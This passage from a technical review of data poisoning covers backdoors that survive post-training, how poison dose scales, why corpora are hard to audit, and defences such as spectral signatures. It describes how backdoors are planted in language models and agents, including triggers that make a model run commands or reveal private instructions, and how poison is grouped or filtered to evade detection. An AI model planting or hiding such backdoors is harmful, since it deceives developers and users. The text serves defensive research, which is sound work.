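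Clean training did not weaken the ordinary-string backdoor in the largest model. Its success rate was 30.2% after pretraining, 92.0% after the first clean stage and 92.7% after the last. Hu and colleagues attribute the jump to the chat format, which the model had not learned before the first stage. The backdoor also worked on file paths that were not in the poisoned data. Without a trigger, the fully trained agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

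#### Stating a rule or demonstrating it

These results come from documents that *state* the rule. For example, a note about a software fix might mention in passing that a certain path calls for a certain command. The older method *demonstrates* the behaviour with a sample conversation in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. In the largest model, demonstrations reached only 3.2% with the ordinary string and practically zero with the rare one.

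Hu and colleagues suggest that later training on clean conversations overwrites the way of responding taught by demonstrations but not the facts taught by statements. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately. The statements also came in 50 writing styles and the demonstrations in 20, so some of the gap could be due to the difference in variety.

A developer can more easily filter out sample conversations than prose, so the more effective design is also harder to remove.

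#### Lower poisoning rates

With less poison, the backdoor nearly disappeared. Hu and colleagues reduced the poisoning rate for the rare string in the 4-billion-weight model and trained once at each rate. They then tested 1,000 prompts, with 32 attempts at each. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the command appeared at least once for about 8 prompts (0.8%). At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, it appeared at least once for about 14 (1.4%). The higher result at the lower rate is presumably chance. The command never appeared on the same tasks without the trigger, so the 14 successes are probably a real trace of the backdoor, but it appeared in only 0.07% of individual attempts.

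### A brand preference that fades

Graf and colleagues also trained models on that kind of poison and got nearly the opposite result. They planted a preference between two brands, such as two car makers, that needed no trigger. Their models had 65 million to 1.3 billion weights and trained on about 40 tokens per weight. They then fine-tuned the models on clean chat and safety examples.

They measured the preference by comparing two sentences that were identical except that the brand names had changed places. A model counted as biased on a question if it gave a higher probability to the sentence favouring the attacker's brand. Clean models did this a little over half the time. The table shows how many percentage points higher the poisoned models scored at a poisoning rate of 0.1%:

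| Model | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | Effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million weights | +18.6 | +7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | 14% |

After pretraining, models of all sizes were about equally biased. Fine-tuning removed most of the bias from the two largest, though the largest kept slightly more than the second largest. Each pair of brands had 20 test questions, so differences of a point or two may mean little.

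The poison in these runs was formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant. Graf and colleagues also tried plain question-and-answer labels and text with no labels, which would be harder to filter. All three formats planted the preference about equally well during pretraining. In the 1.3-billion-weight model, 2.2 points of the preference remained after fine-tuning with the question-and-answer format, and none remained with the unlabelled text.

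### When clean training removes poison

The agent backdoor and the brand preference differ in so many ways that no single explanation can claim the credit:

| Possible reason | Agent backdoor | Brand preference | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Needs one | Affects all questions about the brands | No direct comparison |
| Model size | Survival rises from 0.6 to 4 billion weights | Survival mostly falls from 65 million to 1.3 billion | Tested within each experiment, with opposite results |
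| Format of the poison | Statements far outlast demonstrations | Labelled text outlasts unlabelled text in the largest model | Tested within each experiment |
| Variety of the poison | Many topics and styles | 40 short texts per run, repeated | Not tested |
| Post-training data | Three stages, mostly on command-line and general tasks | One stage of chat and safety examples | Not tested by swapping the data |
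| Measurement | Any success in 32 attempts | Average preference between two sentences | Not tested |

The lack of a trigger cannot fully explain why the brand preference faded. Zhang and colleagues also planted product preferences and false comparisons without a trigger, and measured them by comparing probabilities. The planted preferences survived two stages of clean post-training. The gibberish backdoor also survived, and up to 100% of triggered prompts still produced gibberish.

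Model size does not explain the difference either, because the two experiments overlap between 0.6 billion and 1.3 billion weights.

The effect of varying the poison's wording is worth testing. In the brand experiment, poisoning the largest model at a rate of 0.1% took 52 million tokens, all from 40 short texts. If each text was roughly 50 tokens long, it would have appeared about 26,000 times. A model could learn those sentences well and still not apply the preference in a conversation with different wording.

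Part of the fading may also come from a change in test format. Graf and colleagues tested each pretrained model in the same format as its poison, but tested the fine-tuned models in a chat format that the poison had not used. The fall in the score therefore combines any forgetting with the effect of the new format. In the agent experiment, the change of format helped the attacker, because the agents could not show the behaviour until they had learned to chat.

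#### Training that contradicts the planted behaviour

Later training most clearly removes a backdoor when the clean data contains examples of the opposite behavior. Zhang and colleagues planted a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests, and it did not measurably survive post-training that included examples of safe answers. The trigger still had an effect, but it often made the model's answers incoherent instead of harmful.

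Souly and colleagues tested whether further training removes a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. As a stand-in for safety training, they fine-tuned the models on German questions with English answers. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 of these examples greatly weakened the backdoor, and with at least 100 its success rate was below 30%. In a 6.9-billion-parameter model poisoned during pretraining, 2,000 examples brought the success rate close to zero.

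Hu and colleagues cite this work as evidence that backdoors survive post-training, but Souly and colleagues report no such finding. Their test does not establish that post-training removes backdoors either, because the researchers knew which behaviour to train against. A developer who does not know about a backdoor cannot deliberately write examples that contradict it. Ordinary safety data might do so by chance, but it is more likely to cover harmful requests than an unusual response to a file path.

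Training on clean data about other subjects can also weaken a backdoor, but slowly. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text, the backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, even though every backdoor had worked almost perfectly at the start. In a fine-tuning experiment where all the poisoned examples came first, training on 100,000 clean examples afterward brought the success rate close to zero.

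Clean training can therefore remove poison, but a developer cannot assume that it has. It also does not protect a model against later poison. *Layer of Truth* studied models that are pretrained further to keep them up to date, and found that their factual beliefs could flip after very little exposure to poisoned text.

### Where a constant number holds

There is good evidence that the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant as the dataset grows, when a trigger produces a simple change in text and the model is tested immediately after training on the poison. Souly and colleagues found this for triggers that produce gibberish and for triggers that switch the language, and in both pretraining and fine-tuning. Dataset size also mattered little in other fine-tuning experiments. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), 100 poisoned examples allowed an attacker to extract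 about 6% to 7.5% of the training data nearly word for word, whether the dataset had 2,500 or 10,000 examples.

The number of poisoned examples needed differs greatly between behaviours. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an agent 161 times and also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Their backdoor never worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, while some of Souly and colleagues' backdoors needed only a few dozen.

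The brand preference suggests that the rule may extend to behaviour without a trigger, at least before fine-tuning. Graf and colleagues reported their results by share, but since each model trained on about 40 tokens per weight, the amount of poison is easy to work out:

| Model | Poisoning rate | Poisoned tokens | Rise in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million weights | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
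| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

Similar amounts of poison had similar effects, even though the poisoned share of the training data differed by a factor of ten. The effects matched less closely in other results. About 600,000 poisoned tokens raised the preference by 16.0 points in the 150-million-weight model, while 520,000 raised it by only 11.2 points in the largest model.

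Nobody has found a fixed number of poisoned documents that works across model sizes for an agent backdoor that must survive post-training. Hu and colleagues tried 250 documents at all three model sizes, and none of the finished agents produced the command. Their documents were about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contained only an eighth as much text as the 250 in the gibberish experiment. But the run with 2,500 documents used slightly more poisoned text than that experiment, and its backdoor still barely worked.

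They also put 50,000 documents with the rare-string rule into datasets of 15 billion, 40 billion and 100 billion tokens for the three models. The agents produced the command for 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% of prompts respectively, though the rates should have been similar if the number of documents alone decided the outcome. Each rate came from a single run, and the runs at 0.1% varied widely, so chance may explain much of the spread. Still, these results do not support using 250 documents as a threshold for attacks on agents.

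General degradation depends on the share of training data that is poisoned, not on a constant number of poisoned examples. In Halder and colleagues' experiments, the damage to performance on clean text grew as a power of the poisoning rate. Adding clean text weakens this kind of poison because the clean examples train the same behaviour that the poison alters. The same holds for an attempt to change how a model depicts dogs, a subject with plenty of clean examples, but there the relevant figure is the poisoned share of the examples about dogs.

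### Whether larger models are more vulnerable

Souly and colleagues argue that attacks become easier as models grow, because a larger dataset draws on more sources that an attacker could reach, while the number of poisoned documents required stays about the same. In their main experiment, larger models were no more sensitive to each poisoned document, since a given number worked about equally well at every model size.

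Hu and colleagues make the stronger claim that the attack itself becomes more effective as models get larger, and their results at a rate of 0.1% support it for documents that state the rule. However, all three models trained on 100 billion tokens, so the smallest received about 167 tokens per weight and the largest only 25. The experiment therefore varied both model size and the amount of data per weight. In the runs with 50,000 documents, where larger models received larger datasets, the middle model was by far the most vulnerable.

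Other evidence on model size is mixed. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear effect of size only for the backdoor that repeats private instructions. This backdoor revealed slightly less of the instructions than an ordinary attack with a handwritten prompt in the smallest model, but more in models with more than a billion weights. Hubinger and colleagues found in a 2024 experiment, which Souly and colleagues discuss, that backdoors lasted better in larger models, but they had inserted the backdoors after pretraining. Larger models kept less of the brand preference.

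Larger models have proved more vulnerable to particular backdoors, but this is not a general rule. Hu and colleagues expect the danger to be at least as severe in frontier models, but their largest model had only 4 billion weights. They also left out a stage that many developers add between pretraining and post-training, which gives more weight to high-quality text. To find out what happens at full scale, Zhang and colleagues proposed that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own pretraining data at several rates and check which ones remain in the finished model.

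## Why the quality of training data is hard to monitor

A planted behaviour can survive further training on clean data, so developers would rather find poisoned data before training begins. But most of their data checks measure things other than poisoning, and a poisoned document can pass all of them.

### What data quality means

*Data quality* covers at least six properties:

| Property | Meaning | Data that lacks it |
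|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Its statements are true | The page claiming that a bicycle helmet failed its safety test |
| Correct labels | Each label fits its example | A picture of a cat with the caption "dog" |
| Coverage | It includes the subjects, languages and people the model will meet | A web crawl with almost no Uyghur |
| Known provenance | Someone recorded where each example came from, when, and who could change it | A picture from a web domain that has changed hands |
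| Legality | The developer may lawfully hold and use it | Images of child abuse |
| Absence of manipulation | Nobody added or altered examples to change the model | Spam sent to make a filter distrust the word "invoice" |

These properties can conflict. A developer who discards every page of unknown authorship improves provenance but may lose the forums where people write in dialect or discuss a rare illness. Training a model to recognise false claims requires including some of them in the data. Data can also have one property without another, so a single quality score can't show which properties are missing. In the "invoice" attack, for example, every label was correct.

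### What filters measure

Duplicate removal measures how much text two documents share. The software breaks each document into short overlapping runs of words and compares the two sets of runs, $A$ and $B$:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Developers can find near-duplicate pages by measuring their Jaccard similarity, $J$, which is the fraction of the pages' distinct word sequences that appear in both. If two pages have 100 distinct sequences between them and share 80, $J$ is 0.8, and the developer will probably keep only one page. Comparing every pair of pages would take too long, so developers often use MinHash, which reduces each page to a short list of numbers and estimates $J$ from how many of them match. Pages that make the same false claim in different words have a low $J$, so they all stay in the training data.

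Language rules measure whether a page looks like normal text. A language identifier scores how closely the page resembles a given language, such as Slovak, and simpler rules count words, symbols and repeated lines. A quality classifier learns to distinguish text the developer considers good from ordinary web pages, then scores each new page by its resemblance to the former.

All of these methods compare a text with other texts. None of them measures intent, which is a fact about the author.

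Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, found that pages from a large machine-generated content farm had passed such filters. They audited the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a public collection of filtered web text in more than a thousand languages. Of the 26.5 million Slovak documents, 1.4 million (5.32%) came from the farm, which was spread over 2,851 free subdomains. A native speaker who did not know where the documents came from judged 14 of 19 sampled farm pages defective, compared with 2 of 25 pages drawn at random from the corpus.

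The farm's pages had an average language score of 0.98, and none had enough near-copies to count as a duplicate. Stricter limits on these signals would have raised the farm's share of the corpus from 5.3% to about 8.6%, because they would have kept 86.6% of the farm but only 52% of everything else. There is no sign that the farm's owners wanted to influence a model, so this was probably spam and not data poisoning, but poisoned text written as fluently would have passed the same checks.

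### How many documents an auditor would have to read

Suppose a corpus contains 155 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned. (That is the number that planted a simple backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments.) An auditor who reads $n$ documents at random misses all the poison with a probability of about

$$\left(1 - \frac{250}{155{,}000{,}000}\right)^{n}$$

For a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document, this has to fall to 5%, which requires

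$$n \approx \ln(20) \times \frac{155{,}000{,}000}{250} \approx 1.9 \text{ million}$$

One person reading a document a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 15 years to audit about 1.9 million documents. The audit would find three poisoned documents on average and leave the rest in the training data. This assumes that the auditor recognises every poisoned document they read. An auditor who recognises only one in ten would have to read about 19 million documents to find as many.

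The number of pages an auditor has to read also grows with the corpus. If an attacker still needs only 250 documents in a crawl of 2 billion pages, the auditor has to read 24 million pages to be very likely to find one. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) criticises research on training data for relying on small samples, and mentions a study of 1 million random web pages. A sample of that size from the 2-billion-page crawl would have only a 12% chance of containing any of the attacker's 250 documents.

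Random sampling works well for common faults. An auditor would need to read only 55 documents from the Slovak corpus for a 95% chance of seeing a page from the content farm.

### Why a good filter still raises too many alarms

An automatic filter can check every document, so it does not have to be lucky. Suppose one catches all 250 poisoned documents and has a false positive rate of 1%. It also flags

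$$0.01 \times 154{,}999{,}750 \approx 1.55 \text{ million}$$

harmless documents, so only one flagged document in about 6,200 is poisoned. A person who reviewed them all at a minute each would need 13 years. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.00016%.

The developer could skip the review and delete everything the filter flags, losing only 1% of the corpus. This is reasonable if the harmless documents among them are ordinary, but not if they include most of the corpus's Slovak poetry or reports of rare side effects. The developer also would not know how much poison remained, because no real filter catches everything.

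#### Illegal images in LAION-5B

Developers trained image generators, including Stable Diffusion, on parts of LAION-5B, a public list of about 5.8 billion links to images. LAION, the non-profit that compiled it, had filtered out suspected images of child sexual abuse before release, but Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, found hundreds that remained. He compared the images' digital fingerprints with those of known illegal pictures, searched for images similar to the matches, and used classifiers. According to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023), his team examined more than 32 million entries and confirmed 1,008 images of abuse, which they considered a significant undercount.

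LAION withdrew the list and checked it against more than 16 million fingerprints (hashes), most from two child-protection organisations. LAION (2024) reported 2,236 matches, or one link in 2.6 million. A random audit would have had to open about 7.8 million pictures for a 95% chance of finding one, and viewing such pictures can be a crime. LAION used the fingerprints to remove the links without opening them. It could do this quickly because it had already hashed its images in early 2023 as a defence against poisoning.

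LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit because many of the links were probably dead. But the limit applies only to images that someone had already catalogued. Thiel also found new candidates that outside experts then confirmed, so the catalogues were incomplete.

For its new version, LAION also removed images that a classifier rated as almost certainly unsafe and whose text contained suspicious keywords. This removed about 65 million images, or 1.1% of the list, which is roughly 29,000 for every known match. LAION could accept the loss because 5.5 billion links remained, but it concluded that filters alone were not reliable enough.

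### Labels with no agreed answer

Labels seem easier to check than intent because an annotator can compare each label with its example. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked labels in ten widely used datasets. They trained a model on each dataset and used it to predict labels for examples it had not been trained on. When the model was much more confident in another label than in the original one, they showed the example to five paid workers. They counted the original label as an error if fewer than three workers supported it.

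On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The rate ranged from 0.15% in MNIST (handwritten digits) to 10.1% in QuickDraw (quick sketches). Only 51% of the flagged examples were mislabeled, so deleting every flagged example would have removed about as many correctly labeled examples as mislabeled ones. The true error rates are probably higher, because nobody checked the examples that the model did not flag.

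Later work on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, suggests that they are. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, had trained annotators label all 50,000 of its validation images again and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images had several valid labels. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared this relabelling with an earlier one called ReaL:

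| Method | ImageNet labels judged wrong |
|---|---|
| A model flags suspicious images and five workers check each one (Northcutt and colleagues) | At least 5.8% |
| Annotators box every noticeable object (Volkov and colleagues, as scored by Guo) | 11.1% |
| People accept or reject classes that models proposed (ReaL, as scored by Guo) | 15.7% |

For 14% of the images, the two full relabellings disagree about whether the original label is right. That is more than the error rate one of them reports. Some of the disagreement comes from ambiguity in the question rather than carelessness. Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators to label every visible object, then found that the answer depended on how far each person zoomed in, and limited the task to objects that stand out at first sight. They also had to decide whether a toy gun counts as a gun. They discovered many of these questions only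 by labelling, so they kept revising the guidelines during the work.

Labels for opinions and social meaning are even harder to check. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) applied its own guidelines to three sets of social media posts and judged 31.7%, 23.3% and 48.7% of the labels wrong, the last in a dataset of hate speech. Rates this high may reflect differences between guidelines as much as mistakes. Most pretraining text has no labels and no list of permitted answers. An auditor can check a stated fact, such as the boiling point of water, but has no agreed correct version of a film review or a political speech to compare the text against.

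Checking a sample can also understate the problem. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports an error rate of 8.97% in the whole training set of a collection of scanned documents. The same researchers had earlier estimated 8.1% for the collection by checking 1,000 documents from each of its 16 categories, and the difference is bigger than chance would explain. One possible reason is that reviewers notice some errors only after seeing many documents, such as when people have labelled the same kind of page in two ways. A sample could miss poisoned documents for the same reason, if each one looks harmless and only the repetition is suspicious.

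Developers often judge training data by how well the resulting model does on a test, so wrong labels in test sets make monitoring harder. Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models at existing error rates. But if mislabelled images had been 6% more common in ImageNet's test set, a small model would have outperformed a larger one on the corrected labels, and a developer using the original labels would not have known this.

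### Rare examples look like mistakes

An obvious way to clean a labelled dataset is to delete the examples that good models get wrong. Guo ran many classifiers on the relabelled ImageNet images, and his figures give the cost of doing so. If $f$ is the share of images flagged, $\theta$ the share of those that have a wrong label, and $\pi$ the share of wrong labels overall, then the rule catches a fraction

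$$c = \frac{\theta f}{\pi}$$

of all the wrong labels. With $\pi$ at 11.1%, two versions of the rule compare as follows:

| Flag an image if | Images flagged | Flagged images with a wrong label | Wrong labels caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| One particular classifier gets it wrong | About 25% | 28% | About 63% |
| All 66 classifiers get it wrong | 3.8% | 61% | About 21% |

The strict rule misses four fifths of the errors, and 39% of the images it flags are correctly labelled. Many of these show several objects. But 11% of the flagged images show a single object that none of the 66 models identified correctly. A developer would especially want to keep these images, because a model can learn the most from them.

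The definition of a fault can also exclude unusual but genuine text. The Slovak audit counted any document that mixed Slovak and Czech as defective. That makes sense for building a clean Slovak corpus, but some people do mix the two languages, and a model trained without such text may work poorly for them.

### Sources that change after the audit

The content farm was almost absent from Slovak web text before 2022, but it supplied 38.7% of the documents from one crawl in early 2023. An audit in 2021 would have been accurate at the time but soon out of date.

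Šuppa and colleagues therefore turned each finding into a test that can be run again on new data. One test counts documents from the farm's web domains. The whole set checks 26.5 million documents in 0.7 seconds because it uses information computed during earlier processing. But when they applied the tests to single crawls, normal variation could set off all seven tests that look for a particular kind of bad document. An operator who raises the limits to avoid these false alarms makes real changes easier to miss. The tests also recognise only known patterns, so they would miss a farm that moved to other domains.

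### Language models as inspectors

A large developer could now afford to have a language model read the first 400 characters of every document in a corpus of 155 million. Šuppa and colleagues measured the cost of doing this at $3.42 per thousand documents, or $0.47 counting only token prices, which comes to between about $72,000 and $530,000 for the whole corpus. Poisoned text can appear later in a document, however, and reading whole documents would cost more.

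Accuracy is a bigger problem than cost. Guo asked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to look for wrong labels and counted an image as mislabelled if both models rejected its label. On 292 random ImageNet images, 68% of the labels they rejected were wrong, and they found 47% of the errors. They did better on images that eight classifiers had all got wrong, with figures of 83% and 66%. But on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, they found only one of the 14 errors that a human annotator had identified. That annotator worked alone and could not decide on 60 of the 200 images, so the comparison is rough. Even so, the models' accuracy on one kind of data is a poor guide to their accuracy on another.

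The results for poison are just as uneven. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a language model caught every example of an ordinary backdoor but under 6% of a subtler poison, and it wrongly flagged 7.8% of clean examples, a rate that would mean 12 million false alarms in the corpus of 155 million. (A later section covers methods built to find poison.)

A model can also search a corpus for faults instead of judging each document. Šuppa and colleagues found the Slovak content farm this way. They gave an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 a set of search and counting tools and let it open up to 300 documents. In three runs, at $2.21 to $2.84 each, it reported seven faults, and the native speaker's judgements supported six. The seventh, a supposed farm of machine-translated pages, was no worse than randomly chosen text. In a simpler method, the same model read 300 documents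 with low language scores and proposed rules from them. This did slightly better for less than half the price, but only the agent measured how common each fault was.

Even the rarest of the confirmed faults made up 0.12% of the corpus, about 740 times the share of the 250 poisoned documents in the example above.

### AI-written text

The Slovak content farm was also a large source of machine-generated text. It supplied 5.3% of the documents but 12.3% of the words, because its pages were longer than average. Such text is contamination in the sense that the developer did not choose it and may not know it is there. It can repeat a model's errors many times in the kind of fluent language that filters are designed to keep.

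Many developers produce AI-written training data on purpose, and it is not always bad. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) studies models that rewrite web pages as tutorials and other structured texts. Its audit checked for leaked test questions by searching the documents for sequences of ten words or tokens that also appear in a test. In the worst case, it flagged 5,991 of 10.5 million documents, or 0.057%. But this search would miss a question that had been reworded, so the low figure is weaker evidence that rewritten text is free of test questions than it would be for copied text.

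Faults in generated text can be hard to notice because they are consistent. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a collection of true and invented answers made to test whether language models are biased when they judge other models' work. A limit on output length was too low for one of the two models writing the answers and cut short every invented answer that this model wrote in Turkish. As a result, the judges appeared to behave differently in different languages. Repeating the experiment, using a large sample and running a controlled test did not reveal that this result was false. The researchers found the cause only when they read the answers.

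If developers train on such text repeatedly, errors can accumulate from one model to the next, in the same way that contamination returns through a model's own answers. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of mistakes in research on language model security, lists this as a pitfall called *model collapse*.

### Damage that appears only after training

Instead of inspecting a source, a developer could train one model with it and one without, and compare the two. This measures the effect directly, but it is expensive. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so the largest model in Souly and colleagues' experiments, with 13 billion weights and 260 billion tokens, needed about

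$$6 \times 13 \times 10^{9} \times 260 \times 10^{9} \approx 2 \times 10^{22}$$

operations. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would take about 1.6 years. Testing 1,000 sources one at a time would take 1,600 chip-years, and commercial models are much larger.

One comparison may not be enough, because the success of Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor varied widely between training runs at the same poisoning rate. Smaller test models would be cheaper, but experiments have produced conflicting results on whether poison survives better in small models or large ones. The developer also has to know what to look for, because a backdoor can leave ordinary test scores unchanged.

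Some faults in training data are found only after a model is released. A language model's vocabulary includes long phrases as single tokens if they were frequent in the text used to build the vocabulary. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) reports that researchers examined GPT-4o's vocabulary after its launch and found that many of its longest Chinese tokens were phrases from spam, pornography, gambling and scams. These tokens gave outsiders evidence about data they could not see, though the text used to build a vocabulary may differ from the text used to train the model.

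### What the rules ask for and what anyone can check

The EU's AI Act sets data requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 10 requires their datasets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. It also requires developers to address the data's origin. Article 15 requires, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning.

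Neither article applies yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The duty to publish a summary of training content has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

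US guidance is voluntary. NIST, the US standards institute, publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, updated in 2025, that classifies poisoning by the attacker's aims, knowledge and access. The taxonomy gives developers and auditors common terms but does not set a test that a dataset must pass. In May 2025, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners advised organisations to track the provenance of their data and protect it with hashes and digital signatures.

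| Requirement or advice | What an auditor can check | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Few errors (Article 10) | The error rate in a sample, under written guidelines | Labels on which careful annotators disagree |
| Known origin (Article 10, CISA) | Whether records exist and match the files | Who wrote a web page, and why |
| Measures against poisoning (Article 15) | Whether they catch poison planted as a test | Whether they catch an unfamiliar kind |
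| Hashes and signatures (CISA) | Whether a file has changed since someone signed it | Whether it was clean at the time |
| Public summary of training content | Which kinds of source the developer names | What the individual documents contain |

An auditor can check how training data was screened much more easily than whether the screening worked. *Chasing Shadows* calls guarantees that training data contains no poison "often unrealistic at scale". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed a repository of important datasets that a trusted body would evaluate for security. This would save each developer from repeating the same checks, but the evaluators would face the same problem of scale as other auditors, and their mistakes would affect everyone who used the repository.

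A developer can still report exactly what it checked. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), which describes a small language model trained on a single graphics processor, explains how the training data was checked for leaked test questions. The final check removed 23 examples, each of which shared 13 consecutive tokens with a test and overlapped with it by at least 60% on a second measure. The report describes the result as "not a proof of zero contamination" and warns that personal, copyrighted or false material may remain.

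## Detecting poisoned data and limiting its effect

A developer that cannot show its data is clean can still try to remove poisoned data before training, reduce its influence during training, or limit the damage afterwards. Hashes and delayed snapshots block certain ways of adding poisoned data to a dataset, but they do nothing about poisoned data that is already there.

### Removing outliers before training

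An attacker who can add only a few examples has an incentive to make them extreme, like the message at $x = 6$ in the toy spam filter. In *outlier removal*, the defender exploits this by measuring how unusual each training example is, deleting the most unusual ones in each class, and training on the rest. The defender doesn't need to know anything about the attack, but does have to decide how much to delete.

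Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five such defences on linear classifiers, each set to delete 5% of every class:

| An example looks unusual if | How poison gets through |
|---|---|
| It is far from the average of its class | Stay just inside the limit |
| It is far from that average along the line joining the two class averages | Stay just inside the limit |
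| Its fifth-nearest neighbour is far away | Place several poisoned examples close together |
| A model trained on all the data fits it badly | Group the poison, so that the model gains more by fitting it |
| It departs from the main patterns of variation in the data | Group the poison, so that it becomes one of those patterns |

Every older attack tested failed against these defences, so the researchers designed new attacks to get past them. Grouping the poison defeats detectors that look for isolated examples. It doesn't defeat the two defences based on class averages, because 3% of the data can hardly move an average. For those, the researchers searched the examples that the defence would keep for the most harmful ones. In the nested problem described earlier, $\mathcal{C}$ is then the set of examples that pass the filter.

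With the defences in place, 3% poisoned data raised the error rate of a spam filter from 3% to 24% and that of a film review classifier from 12% to 29%. Grouping the poisoned examples also does little to weaken the attack. For two common linear classifiers, Koh and colleagues proved that copies of just two examples, one per class, can achieve whatever a more varied set can, as long as the set of permitted examples is fixed and convex. Small random changes to the copies stop the defender from removing them as duplicates.

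The attacker in these experiments knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. Few outsiders know that much, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to a prediction of what real attacks would do. But a defence that works only against attackers who haven't read about it is weak when the dataset and its filters are public.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked for poison in a network's internal representation of each example instead of in the raw data. Their method has six steps:

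1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. Take the examples with one label, and record the list of numbers $R(x_i)$ by which a late layer of the network represents each of them.
3. Subtract the average $\bar R$ and find the direction $v$ in which the results vary most.
4. Score each example by the square of its position along that direction, $\big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$.
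5. Delete the examples with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as could plausibly be poisoned, and repeat for every label.
6. Train a new network from scratch on what remains.

Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the examples with one label is poisoned, and the average poisoned representation differs from the average clean one by $\Delta$. If $\Sigma_D$ and $\Sigma_W$ are the covariance matrices of the clean and poisoned examples, the covariance of the mixture is

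$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\Sigma_D + \varepsilon\Sigma_W + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^\top$$

The last term adds variation along $\Delta$. If it is large enough, the direction of greatest variation points towards the poison. Tran and colleagues proved that the method separates the two groups almost completely when

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance of either group in any direction. At $\varepsilon = 5\%$, the averages have to be about $11\sigma$ apart. For 250 documents among 155 million, the distance would be about $1{,}900\sigma$. The method may work at smaller distances than the proof requires, but rare poison is harder to find, and web text has no labels that would divide it into smaller groups.

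On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 in each of ten classes, 250 poisoned images usually planted a working backdoor. After the suspected images were deleted and the network was retrained, the trigger's success rate was within 1.5 percentage points of its rate on a clean network. In the worst run, 57 of the 250 poisoned images remained, too few to keep the backdoor working. The defender has to train the network twice and needs an upper limit on the number of poisoned images. With a limit of 250 per class, the procedure would delete 3,750 images, including at least 3,500 clean ones (7% of the training set). The deletions did not noticeably reduce accuracy.

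The method depends on the network representing poisoned and clean data differently. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) used poisoned images whose representations resembled those of the class they were placed in. The researchers ran the defence on only the poisoned class and set it to flag about 135 of 800 images, more than the 100 that were poisoned. For most pairs of classes, it flagged none of the poisoned images. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) attributes such failures to the assumption, made in many data-cleaning defences, that poisoned data lies far from clean data.

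Draganov and colleagues evaded eleven defences that filter or rewrite the data, including spectral signatures. For example, they told a model to love the United Kingdom, had it write short answers to everyday prompts, and deleted every answer that mentioned the country or showed detectable warmth towards it. Models fine-tuned on the remaining answers still came to favour the United Kingdom, even when another model had paraphrased every answer first.

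Most of these datasets consisted entirely of poison, so there was no unusual minority for a detection method to find. Clean data also weakens this attack more than it weakens Souly and colleagues' backdoors. The attack worked as well with 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 as with 4,000 among 10,000, so its success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number.

### Limiting the influence of each example

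*Robust estimation* leaves the poison in the data but limits its effect. Suppose nine clean examples would each change a weight by 1, and a poisoned one would change it by 101. Averaging the ten changes gives 11, but taking the median gives 1. Capping every change at 2 before averaging gives 1.1. Both methods assume that poisoned examples are a minority, and capping also requires knowing how large a normal change is.

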